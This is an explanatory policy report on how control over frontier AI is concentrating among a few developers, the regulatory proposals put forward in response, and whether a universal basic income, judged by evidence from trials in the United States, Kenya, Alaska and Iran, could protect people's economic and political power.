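Anthropic's trust is unusual, but founder control is common in technology. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together have a majority at its parent company. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

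### What concentrates control

Almost no one can afford to build a frontier model. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars, and says universities essentially can't get access to the best systems, even though their research made those systems possible. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing showed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Zinner reports that Anthropic's total commitments had reached about $900 billion by November, with $70.7 billion due within a year.

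AI that speeds up AI research could widen the leader's advantage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's business plan depends on automating this research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do so.

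Using AI to speed up AI research concentrates control only if some companies benefit much more than others. Suppose one company starts with a six-month lead, and its best model doubles its pace of research while a rival's weaker model makes the rival one and a half times as fast. After a year, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival 18, so the lead has grown from six months' worth to twelve. If AI had doubled both companies' pace, the lead would have stayed at six months' worth, which the rival could cover in three months.

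Developers also keep some strong models from the public. Anthropic decided in 2026 that Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, was too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar AI.

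This was probably safer than releasing Mythos to everyone at once, but it meant that a private company decided which organisations could defend themselves first. A government without access would have to ask a foreign company for help protecting its networks. The company would have this power only until others built a comparable model, though that might be long enough to matter in a crisis.

### What spreads it

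Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, are the main counterweight to concentrated control. A developer can't cut off someone who has already downloaded its model, as it could a customer who rents access. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months.

A lead of a few months could still be decisive if the leader's AI were improving very fast. A second problem, raised by Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, is that people need capital to profit from an open model. A small business can download a large model for free but may be unable to afford the chips to run it. The supply of new open models also depends on a few companies that could stop publishing them.

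The price of using AI at any given level of ability has fallen quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the cost of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Lower prices let many more people use AI, but they do much less to spread control of the newest models, which keep getting more expensive to build.

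Competition between AI companies is a stronger check for now. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz thinks it still lost ground to OpenAI. Chipmakers and model developers also have different interests. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more companies build models.

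### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people who worry about AI's dangers would prefer fewer developers. A company with a one-year lead can spend three months testing a model and stay ahead, but a one-month lead is too short for that. With fewer developers, there are also fewer places a dangerous model could leak from. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of a disastrous leak each year, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be about 10% with five developers and 33% with twenty.

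That calculation leaves out what the remaining developers might do with their power. The danger of an AI-enabled coup, for example, is greater when one project is far ahead. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he thinks safety has become a reason for a handful of companies to decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do.

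Konwinski also disputes that secrecy makes AI safer. He argues that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so if AI is extremely dangerous, more of the best researchers should be studying it. He also compares AI to the internet, which he says grew quickly because its early designers let anyone build on it.

The internet is a mixed example. Its protocols stayed open, but a few companies came to dominate search, online shopping and social media. Konwinski's point about finding mistakes is stronger, but it doesn't require giving everyone a copy of the model. A company could let many independent researchers examine a model on its own computers. The company would then choose the researchers, unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

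Amodei shares some of this unease. In an interview quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), he said that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Yet his strategy gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

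### How 272 experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, suggests that many specialists take concentrated power about as seriously as AI weapons. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

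The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They gave "power centralization" an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three top risks, which each scored 3.49. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. When each expert named three top concerns, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often, at 26.8%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists.

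Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as a summary of beliefs. The percentages don't measure the chance that a narrow elite will take over, because the survey's definition of power centralisation also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so people who already worried about concentrated power may have been more likely to rate it.

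For most risks, the experts thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for prevention, while users and the public were the most vulnerable. For power centralisation, this means relying on the organisations most likely to gain from it to prevent it.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His November essay proposes a law based on five principles:

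1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. Governments and industry would control the overall pace of progress.

He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He has a point, because a company that trained a stronger model every four months could still use its newest model for research 88% of the time with a 14-day wait, compared with 25% with a 90-day wait.

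Other critics think the proposals would help Anthropic too much. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Regulatory capture happens when companies gain enough influence over regulation to make it serve their own interests. On the left, Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

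Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite such accusations, and that warning people about its own products is bad for business. His proposals would also restrict Anthropic, since he suggests letting the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. That could mean the danger is obvious to everyone who builds AI, or that the leading companies all expect to gain from rules that keep others out.

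The details of a law would show whom it favoured, which guessing at motives cannot settle. If a law required an audit that cost $20 million, the audit would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in a quarter, but a fifth of the annual revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. A law could avoid this problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

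The waiting period might even weaken the leader's advantage, because the company with the best model would lose the most from not using it. The power to block training is harder to judge, because a president could use it against companies that had criticised the government. A federal judge found that the Trump administration had retaliated against Anthropic in this way, though by other means. The power would be safer with an agency that is independent of the president and whose decisions courts can review.

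A weak regulator would have the opposite problem. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which a government body tests models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if the testers miss a deadline. The framework would restrain companies only if the testers had enough staff to keep up. The institute adds that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since they would have only about five companies to assess.

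Congress may take up the subject in 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### Whom the other remedies would empower

| Remedy | Who would gain power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposals | Regulators and independent evaluators | A government could use them against its critics |
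| Antitrust law | Smaller rivals and business customers | Cases take years |
| Public compute | Researchers, and the officials who choose among them | Companies have far more money |
| Open release | Anyone with enough hardware | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Bargaining over data | People whose work AI companies train on | Companies may find other data |

Antitrust law could stop Google or Amazon from using its stake in Anthropic to weaken competition, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. The following year, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. An AI company could gain or lose a commanding lead in far less time.

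Antitrust law can also hinder safety, because competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking it. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting the law suspended so they can "form a cartel". A law that required every company to slow down would remove the need for a private agreement.

Konwinski prefers a research commons, in which public money and donations would give scientists frontier-scale compute without requiring them to join a leading company. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It might still train enough independent experts to check those companies' claims, which would cost much less than competing with them.

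Vincent and colleagues want writers, journalists, scientists and others who produce information to bargain jointly with AI companies over how it is used. A single journalist who refuses to let a company train on their articles has almost no effect, but thousands who refused together might. This would give people something to withhold even if employers needed less of their work. It would work best for new information, such as fresh reporting or scientific data, because AI companies already have copies of much of the rest.

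## What a universal basic income is, what it costs and what trials found

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. The Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes the idea, adds that each payment should go to an individual rather than a household, so a woman who left her husband would keep hers. Most other remedies for concentrated control instead restrain AI companies or help their rivals.

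Means-tested aid goes only to people whose income or savings are below a limit, and it shrinks as they earn more. If a benefit falls by 60 cents for each extra dollar of pay, someone who earns another $100 ends up only $40 better off. People also have to apply, and Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal Basic Income* that queues and loss of dignity deter some of the neediest from applying.

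Under a negative income tax, the tax office pays people with low incomes and taxes everyone else. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 30%, someone with no income gets $12,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets $6,000, and someone who earns $40,000 neither gets nor owes anything. A UBI of $12,000 with a 30% tax on all other income would leave each of them with the same amount. In practice, though, the tax office has to know people's incomes before it can pay a negative income tax, so someone who lost a job in March might wait months for help, whereas a basic income would keep arriving.

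### How it became an answer to automation

In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed giving everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50, as compensation for the private ownership of land. Some supporters of UBI now make a similar argument about the data that AI companies train on. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists called for an income as a right because of automation, warning President Lyndon Johnson that machines would break the connection between jobs and incomes.

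More than three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in a 2016 referendum, as Nicholson notes in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. AI executives have been more enthusiastic, though they disagree about what form it should take.

Elon Musk wants a "universal high income". In a 2026 post quoted in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026), he called federal cheques "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, also supports a basic income, according to *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026). He told the BBC in 2024 that he had advised British officials that it was a good idea.

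Sam Altman of OpenAI helped pay for the best-known American trial, but in an April 2026 interview quoted by Weeks he said he no longer believed in a universal basic income "as much as I once did". He now prefers collective ownership of computing power or company shares.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a basic income only under certain conditions. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. This support might take the form of a UBI, and taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains could fund it. The same document outlines Anthropic's economic proposals for three levels of disruption. At 5% or 10% unemployment, they rely on measures such as wage insurance, retraining and more generous unemployment benefits. They include a basic income only as an option for unprecedented unemployment.

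### Gross cost and net cost

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $3.24 trillion annually. That is about 10.5% of the country's GDP in 2025, 62% of what the federal government collected that year, and twice what it spent on Social Security. Anthropic has pledged $350 million for economic research and fellowships, which is about 0.01% of the cost of one year's payments.

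Even so, $12,000 would leave a single person with no other income below the official poverty guideline, which was $15,650 in 2025. The government could save money by ending other benefits, but the average retired worker gets about $24,000 a year from Social Security, so replacing pensions with a basic income would halve many pensioners' incomes.

The cost would be similar in Britain. Nicholson estimates that paying every adult £400 a month would cost more than £200 billion a year, comparable to the budget of the National Health Service.

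These are gross costs, the total value of all the payments. Many people would pay some or all of the money back in tax, so the net cost, the amount that moves from some people to others, is much smaller. Suppose a country has four adults, pays each a basic income of $12,000 and funds it with a flat tax of 30%.

| Earnings | Tax | Basic income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
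| $20,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | +$6,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | −$18,000 |

The government pays out $48,000, but $30,000 of that goes to people who pay the same amount back in tax. Only the remaining $18,000 is redistributed, and all of it comes from the person who earns $100,000.

Opponents who quote only the gross cost therefore make UBI sound more expensive than it is. But the net cost leaves out the tax's possible effect on work. Everyone in the example, including the person who breaks even, keeps only 70 cents of each extra dollar they earn, so some of them might work less. The 30% tax also funds only the basic income, so schools, roads and the army would need further taxes.

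The United States could pay for the same grant with a lower tax rate, because its GDP per adult is nearly three times the $40,000 average in the example. The size of the reduction would depend on how much of the country's income the tax covered.

### Why automation changes who has to pay

Suppose a basic income costs 10% of national income and wages make up 60%. A tax on wages alone would have to take about 17% of them (10 ÷ 60) to fund it. If AI reduced wages to 20% of national income, the tax would have to take 50% of them, and if wages fell to 10% of national income, it would have to take all wages.

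A tax on income from capital, such as profits, dividends and rent, could fund the same basic income at a lower rate as wages shrank and capital's share of national income grew. The rate would have to be 25% if capital received 40% of national income, but only 12.5% if it received 80%. So if AI does most of the work, the tax has to move from wages to capital. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, expects income to shift dramatically toward capital, according to Fortune (2026).

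Growth would make a fixed grant easier to fund. If national income doubled while the labour share halved to 30%, total wages would be unchanged, and a 17% tax on them would still pay for the original grant. But people living on that grant would fall further behind the machines' owners. Keeping the grant at 10% of national income would require raising the wage tax to 33%.

Capital is harder to tax than wages, partly because it can move more easily than workers can. A software company can transfer its patents to an Irish subsidiary, pay that subsidiary for using them, and report much of its profit in Ireland. Governments also compete to attract companies. The average corporate tax rate across the countries the OECD tracks fell from about 28% in 2000 to 21% in 2024. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum rate of 15%, but the United States later won an exemption for its multinationals.

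The timing of taxes is another difficulty. Employers deduct tax from wages before workers receive them, but an American founder whose shares rise in value by $1 billion owes no income tax on the gain until they sell. They can borrow against the shares in the meantime, and if they die without selling, their heirs never pay income tax on that gain.

Governments can still tax capital. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and nobody can move land or easily move a finished data centre. A government can also tax a company's sales to the country's residents, wherever the company is based. The obstacle is at least as much political as technical, because the people who would pay have the most money to spend on lobbying.

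OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, on lasting profits from AI and on automated labour, according to The Decoder. The tax on automated labour would be hard to define. A bank that replaced 500 clerks with software would clearly have automated their work, but there would be no replaced workers to count at a new bank that had never employed clerks.

### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

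The US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax between 1968 and 1980. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) note in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the results are hard to rely on, because officials made mistakes in assigning people to groups, many participants dropped out and some misreported their incomes.

Their own study is a much better test. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory that Altman helped fund, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around the Dallas and Chicago areas. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month. The other 2,000 got $50 a month and were the comparison group. Nobody had to work or answer the researchers' questions to keep the money.

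People often misreport the trial. *From innovation to inequality* (White, 2025) wrongly says that all 3,000 participants received $1,000. Many accounts also use results from the first version of the paper, such as a fall of 2 percentage points in employment. The researchers revised these results in September 2025, after adding employers' records, but OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* still gives the earlier employment figure.

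In the revised results, the share of people in work was 3.9 percentage points lower among those who got $1,000 than in the comparison group. They worked one to two fewer hours a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Their own yearly income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 lower. For every extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by around 29 cents, so the average household was still about $8,000 a year better off.

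Recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or looking for jobs. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, and saved very little. The researchers estimate that recipients ended the trial with about $1,000 more net debt than the comparison group, though this figure is uncertain.

The extra money let recipients take longer to find a job, but the jobs they found were no better. Their average spell without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the 7.8 months in the comparison group. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small improvements in working conditions and wage increases of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to do so.

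The payments did little for health. In a separate paper from the trial, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and access to food improved a lot in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level. Recipients went to hospital more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Neither surveys nor blood tests showed any improvement in their physical health.

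Whether people worked less seems to depend on how much money they got and for how long. Between 2017 and 2025, American organisations ran at least 122 pilots of guaranteed income. Across the 30 randomised pilots with published results on work, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026). But many pilots were small or brief. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid people $400 a month for nine months during the pandemic. The fall in earnings in the OpenResearch trial grew over its three years, so a shorter study would have missed much of it.

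*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a German trial that paid just over a hundred people €1,200 a month for three years. The organisers reported in 2025 that recipients had worked about as much as the comparison group. But with so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a fall in work of the size Vivalt and colleagues found.

This evidence suggests that people have exaggerated both the risk that recipients would stop working and the chance that a few years of cash would improve their careers or health.

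### Did the money change people's politics?

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that, in the same trial, an extra $1,000 a month had no effect on whether people voted or took part in politics in other ways. The study used official voting records as well as surveys and interviews. Richer people usually vote more than poorer people, and the result was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that difference.

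Recipients' policy views, trust in government and support for democracy hardly changed. Some evidence suggested that they came to see work as more important and to favour requiring it for government benefits. They also felt slightly warmer towards other racial groups and their state's governor, possibly because they were in a better mood.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* gives a good reason not to apply this result directly to a national programme. The money came from charities, so recipients had no politician to thank and no public benefit to defend. A government basic income might draw people into politics, as Social Security did for American pensioners, but the trial suggests that money alone is not enough to do so.

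### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly runs a much longer trial in 295 Kenyan villages. Unlike the American one, it pays every adult in a village. Payments began in 2018 and arrive by mobile phone. Two of the researchers, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of the charity.

| Group | Villages | What each adult receives |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
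| Short-term | 80 | $0.75 a day for two years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

The daily amount is small but enough for basic food and perhaps some schooling or medical care. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, when all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. Only the long-term group expected another ten years of payments.

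People in the long-term villages worked about as much in total as those in the comparison villages, but they spent fewer hours labouring on other people's farms and more running their own businesses, mostly small shops. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their profits nearly doubled. Households ate more protein, and fewer people reported depression.

Expecting future payments changed what people did. The short-term villages had received as much money by then but started fewer businesses. People who expected 12 years of payments were also far more likely to join savings clubs, apparently to afford larger investments. But the lump sum had at least as much effect on business as the long-term promise. A single payment may therefore be a cheaper way to help poor people start businesses.

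Wages rose in the long-term villages, probably because employers had to compete with villagers' own businesses for labor. Employers in Texas and Illinois had no reason to offer better jobs, because the 1,000 recipients were scattered among millions of workers. This may be the most useful difference between the two trials, because a national basic income would reach everybody, as the village payments did.

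Nicholson argues that a basic income would push up prices where supply can't easily grow, as in housing and health care. In Kenya, Banerjee and colleagues found no clear rise in the price of everyday goods, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Land values did rise, which fits Nicholson's argument. They rose partly because people improved their land, and probably also because the villages became better places to live.

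Phone surveys in 2020 found that recipients were somewhat less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed during the pandemic, but the earlier income gains from their new businesses had disappeared. The last payments are due in about 2030, so the trial's long-term results are not yet known.

News reports sometimes confuse this trial with other work by GiveDirectly. TIME (2026) describes a study in which infant mortality fell by 48% among Kenyan households that received cash from the charity. That study tested one-off payments to poor households, not a basic income.

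In poor countries more generally, cash seems to make people work slightly more. A review of 72 programmes, whose abstract appears in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, found gains in income and in the amount of work people did. This is probably because many people in poor villages want to start a business but can't borrow the money. Someone in Dallas with a job and a credit card has less to gain this way.

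### A permanent payment in a country without jobs

No trial has tested a basic income that everyone in a country receives for life. The closest case is Alaska, which has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2018) found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on.

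The trials also left out the taxes. Charities and donors supplied the money, so recipients got $1,000 a month without paying an extra 30% tax on their earnings. A national scheme would hand out cash and raise people's taxes, and both could lead them to work less. But employers who needed staff might raise wages, which would bring some people back to work.

The harder problem is that everyone in these trials lived in an economy where employers still needed workers. Americans who cut their hours could increase them again when the payments stopped, and most did not depend on the payments for their whole income. If AI had taken most jobs, people would have little work to give up. The main result of the American trial, a fall of an hour or two of work a week, would hardly matter compared with whether the payments were enough to live on and kept coming.

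Researchers can't create those conditions in a few counties or villages. A charity can set aside 12 years of payments in advance, but a legislature can change a national payment every year.

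## Would a basic income protect people's power?

A basic income gives people leverage over employers. Someone who can pay the rent without a job can turn down a bad one, so employers have to offer something better. But in a country where machines did most of the work, most people would have no employer to bargain with and would mainly need protection from whoever paid the basic income.

### The power to say no

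The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. An enslaved person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Pettit calls this kind of power domination.

Unemployment benefits make people less dependent on an employer, but they give power to the officials who decide whether an applicant has really been looking for work. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (Drugge, 2025) explains how this worry has led Pettit and others to favour a basic income, which leaves officials almost nothing to decide because everyone gets it.

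Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, defines freedom as "the power to say no" and illustrates it with a story about a student who, driving home to Nevada, passes a small casino surrounded by empty land. The games are unfair, but anybody who dislikes them can leave and raise sheep instead. Twenty years later, casinos own the whole state. The student can refuse to work for any particular casino but has to work for one of them to eat, and each owner can truthfully deny forcing anybody to work there.

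Widerquist concludes that people who must work for an owner to survive are in effect forced labourers, even if no employer threatens them. The law forces them by keeping them off everyone else's land. A basic income would give them something to live on while they refused to work for an owner.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue in *Basic income* that the payment must be both universal and free of work requirements. If people lose a benefit when they start earning, they may be afraid to take a job that could end next month. If they lose it when they turn a job down, bad employers can count on applicants who can't refuse.

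A basic income could also make strikes last longer. A worker with $3,000 in savings and essential bills of $2,000 a month can strike for about six weeks. With a basic income of $1,000 a month, the same savings would last three months. Most American states deny strikers unemployment benefits, but strikers would receive a basic income without needing anyone's approval.

### When quitting is a weak threat

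A worker who threatens to quit needs the legal right to leave, a good chance of another job and money to live on in the meantime. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2020), in *Exit strategy or exit trap?*, point out that a basic income provides only the money. If fifty people have applied for a cleaner's job, the employer can ignore the cleaner's threat to quit, and a cleaner who quits anyway may end up with worse work or none.

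The trials fit this. Wages rose in the Kenyan villages, where every adult got the money, while the scattered recipients in Texas and Illinois did not find better jobs. A national basic income might therefore help workers more by making labour scarcer than by letting individuals threaten to quit. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere accept that scarcer labour could push up wages.

The effect also depends on what the basic income replaces. Two months after losing a job, a single person on two-thirds of the average wage gets about 65% of their former pay in the average OECD country, and 78% in Denmark. At the average rate, someone who had taken home $3,000 a month would get $1,950. If a government replaced unemployment insurance with a basic income of $1,000 a month, that person would get $950 less.

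Drugge argues that people judge such a loss against the income they are used to, and many have rents or mortgages to match. They would have more reason to fear losing their jobs, even if $1,000 was enough to keep them out of poverty. But gig workers and others who can't count on unemployment insurance would be safer. A basic income paid on top of insurance would avoid most of this problem, but it would cost more.

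*Work, Domination, and the False Hope of Universal Basic Income* calls approaches that put basic income first "doubtful at best". *Freedom, exit and basic income* accepts many of the criticisms but distinguishes between reducing an employer's power and eliminating it. That distinction seems right, because a worker who can go three months without pay is in a stronger position than one who can go six weeks, even though both still take orders at work.

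### A payment the government can stop

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, an employer buys guns to make refusing work worse for the worker. A government that paid everyone's income could punish refusal more cheaply, by stopping the payments. Someone who lived on $1,000 a month and lost it for joining a protest would in effect be fined $12,000 a year, and the government would save that money.

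Conservatives have been quick to see this danger. Auron MacIntyre writes in Blaze Media's *Universal basic income is a dangerous delusion* that "every payment can become a point of pressure." Democracies have pressured protesters through their bank accounts before. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protesters who had blocked central Ottawa with trucks. The banks released the money within weeks, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government had not been justified in using those powers.

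A universal payment gives individuals some protection against this. An official can quietly reject one person's application for a means-tested benefit, but to stop one person's basic income the government would have to break or change a rule that covers everybody. Some philosophers, including Frank Lovett, would put the payment in the constitution so that a new majority could not easily change that rule.

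A cut to everyone's basic income is harder to prevent. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that a basic income would depend on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state keeps supporting people whose work has become almost worthless.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many elderly, disabled and destitute people. Wealthy taxpayers fund the courts and inspectors that make other wealthy people pay their taxes too, and this could continue even if few people worked. Still, they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee, since a shock could end an arrangement that depended only on how the rich treated one another.

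### Alaska's dividend and the 2016 cut

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The state can't spend the fund's principal without another amendment. Since 1982 it has used some of the investment income to pay residents a yearly dividend. By law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and divides half of that among eligible residents.

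In 2016, after oil prices fell, the legislature followed this formula and set aside about $1.36 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $696 million, so each resident got $1,022, roughly half of what they had expected. Restoring the money required three-quarters of legislators to vote against Walker, and they never held a vote. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut necessary to ensure future dividends.

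A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The state constitution protects the fund, but the Alaska Supreme Court held in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

The legislature now chooses the amount. In 2026 it chose $1,000 each for nearly 600,000 people, plus $200 each to help with energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026)). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and American prices have more than tripled since.

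The fund itself is doing well. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) put its value at $91.9 billion. The $3.8 billion was about two-thirds of the revenue that the state could spend freely. The $1,200 dividends cost around $720 million, less than a fifth of that transfer. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so a bigger dividend would require new taxes or leave less money for schools and other services.

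Alaskans made these choices in competitive elections, and most of them had jobs. They also cared about the dividend, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore it in full. But the payment stayed below the amount set by the formula in most of the years that followed. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that candidates promise dividends every election year.

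In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 per person, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. At a 5% return, $10,000 would yield $500 a year, about half of even the reduced dividend of roughly $1,000. Four days before the August primary, Stone's *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development* (2026) listed paying a dividend among Walker's aims.

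Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins plans to amend the constitutional rules for the fund. In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) argues that the amendment should also guarantee the dividend, because protecting only the fund would secure the government's revenue while leaving families at risk of dividend cuts.

Alaska's experience shows that voters can keep a universal payment going for more than 40 years without controlling its size. They might fight much harder for a payment they lived on. In White (2026), *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, a financial adviser suggests spending a third of the money, saving a third and splurging with the rest, which few people could do with their whole income.

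### Iran's payments and inflation

Iran has come closer to a national basic income. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of heavily subsidised fuel and bread. To compensate, it offered every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) found little sign that the payments made people work less.

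The government kept the payment at 455,000 rials while prices rose. By the end of 2018 prices had more than tripled, so the payment had lost over two-thirds of its value without anyone announcing a cut. Openly asking people to give it up was much less effective. When the government appealed to better-off Iranians to do so in 2014, about 73 million people, the great majority of the population, applied to keep it.

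Even moderate inflation of 20% a year would cut the value of a fixed payment by 60% in five years. Van Parijs and Vanderborght want a basic income to rise automatically with the cost of living, as American Social Security has since 1975. This would help, but the government usually measures the cost of living and could understate inflation, as Argentina's did for years after 2007.

Iran's payments did little to protect people who opposed the government. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices and promised new cash payments to about 60 million people. When protests broke out anyway, security forces killed more than 300 people, by Amnesty International's count.

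### Do cash payments win votes?

Politicians who need votes have a reason to keep paying a basic income if recipients reward them for it. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011) tested whether recipients do so in Uruguay, where a new left-wing government paid poor households a monthly sum from 2005 to 2007. Officials calculated a poverty score for each applicant and paid those on one side of a cut-off. Families just above and just below the cut-off were almost equally poor, so any large difference in their politics probably came from the money.

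Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the difference remained after the payments ended. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that poor voters had learned which politicians were willing to help them, which is a more rational response than gratitude.

Evidence from Mexico is weaker. Ana De La O (2013) found that a cash programme there had raised turnout and the governing party's vote. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera (2020) reanalysed the data, corrected errors and found no clear effect.

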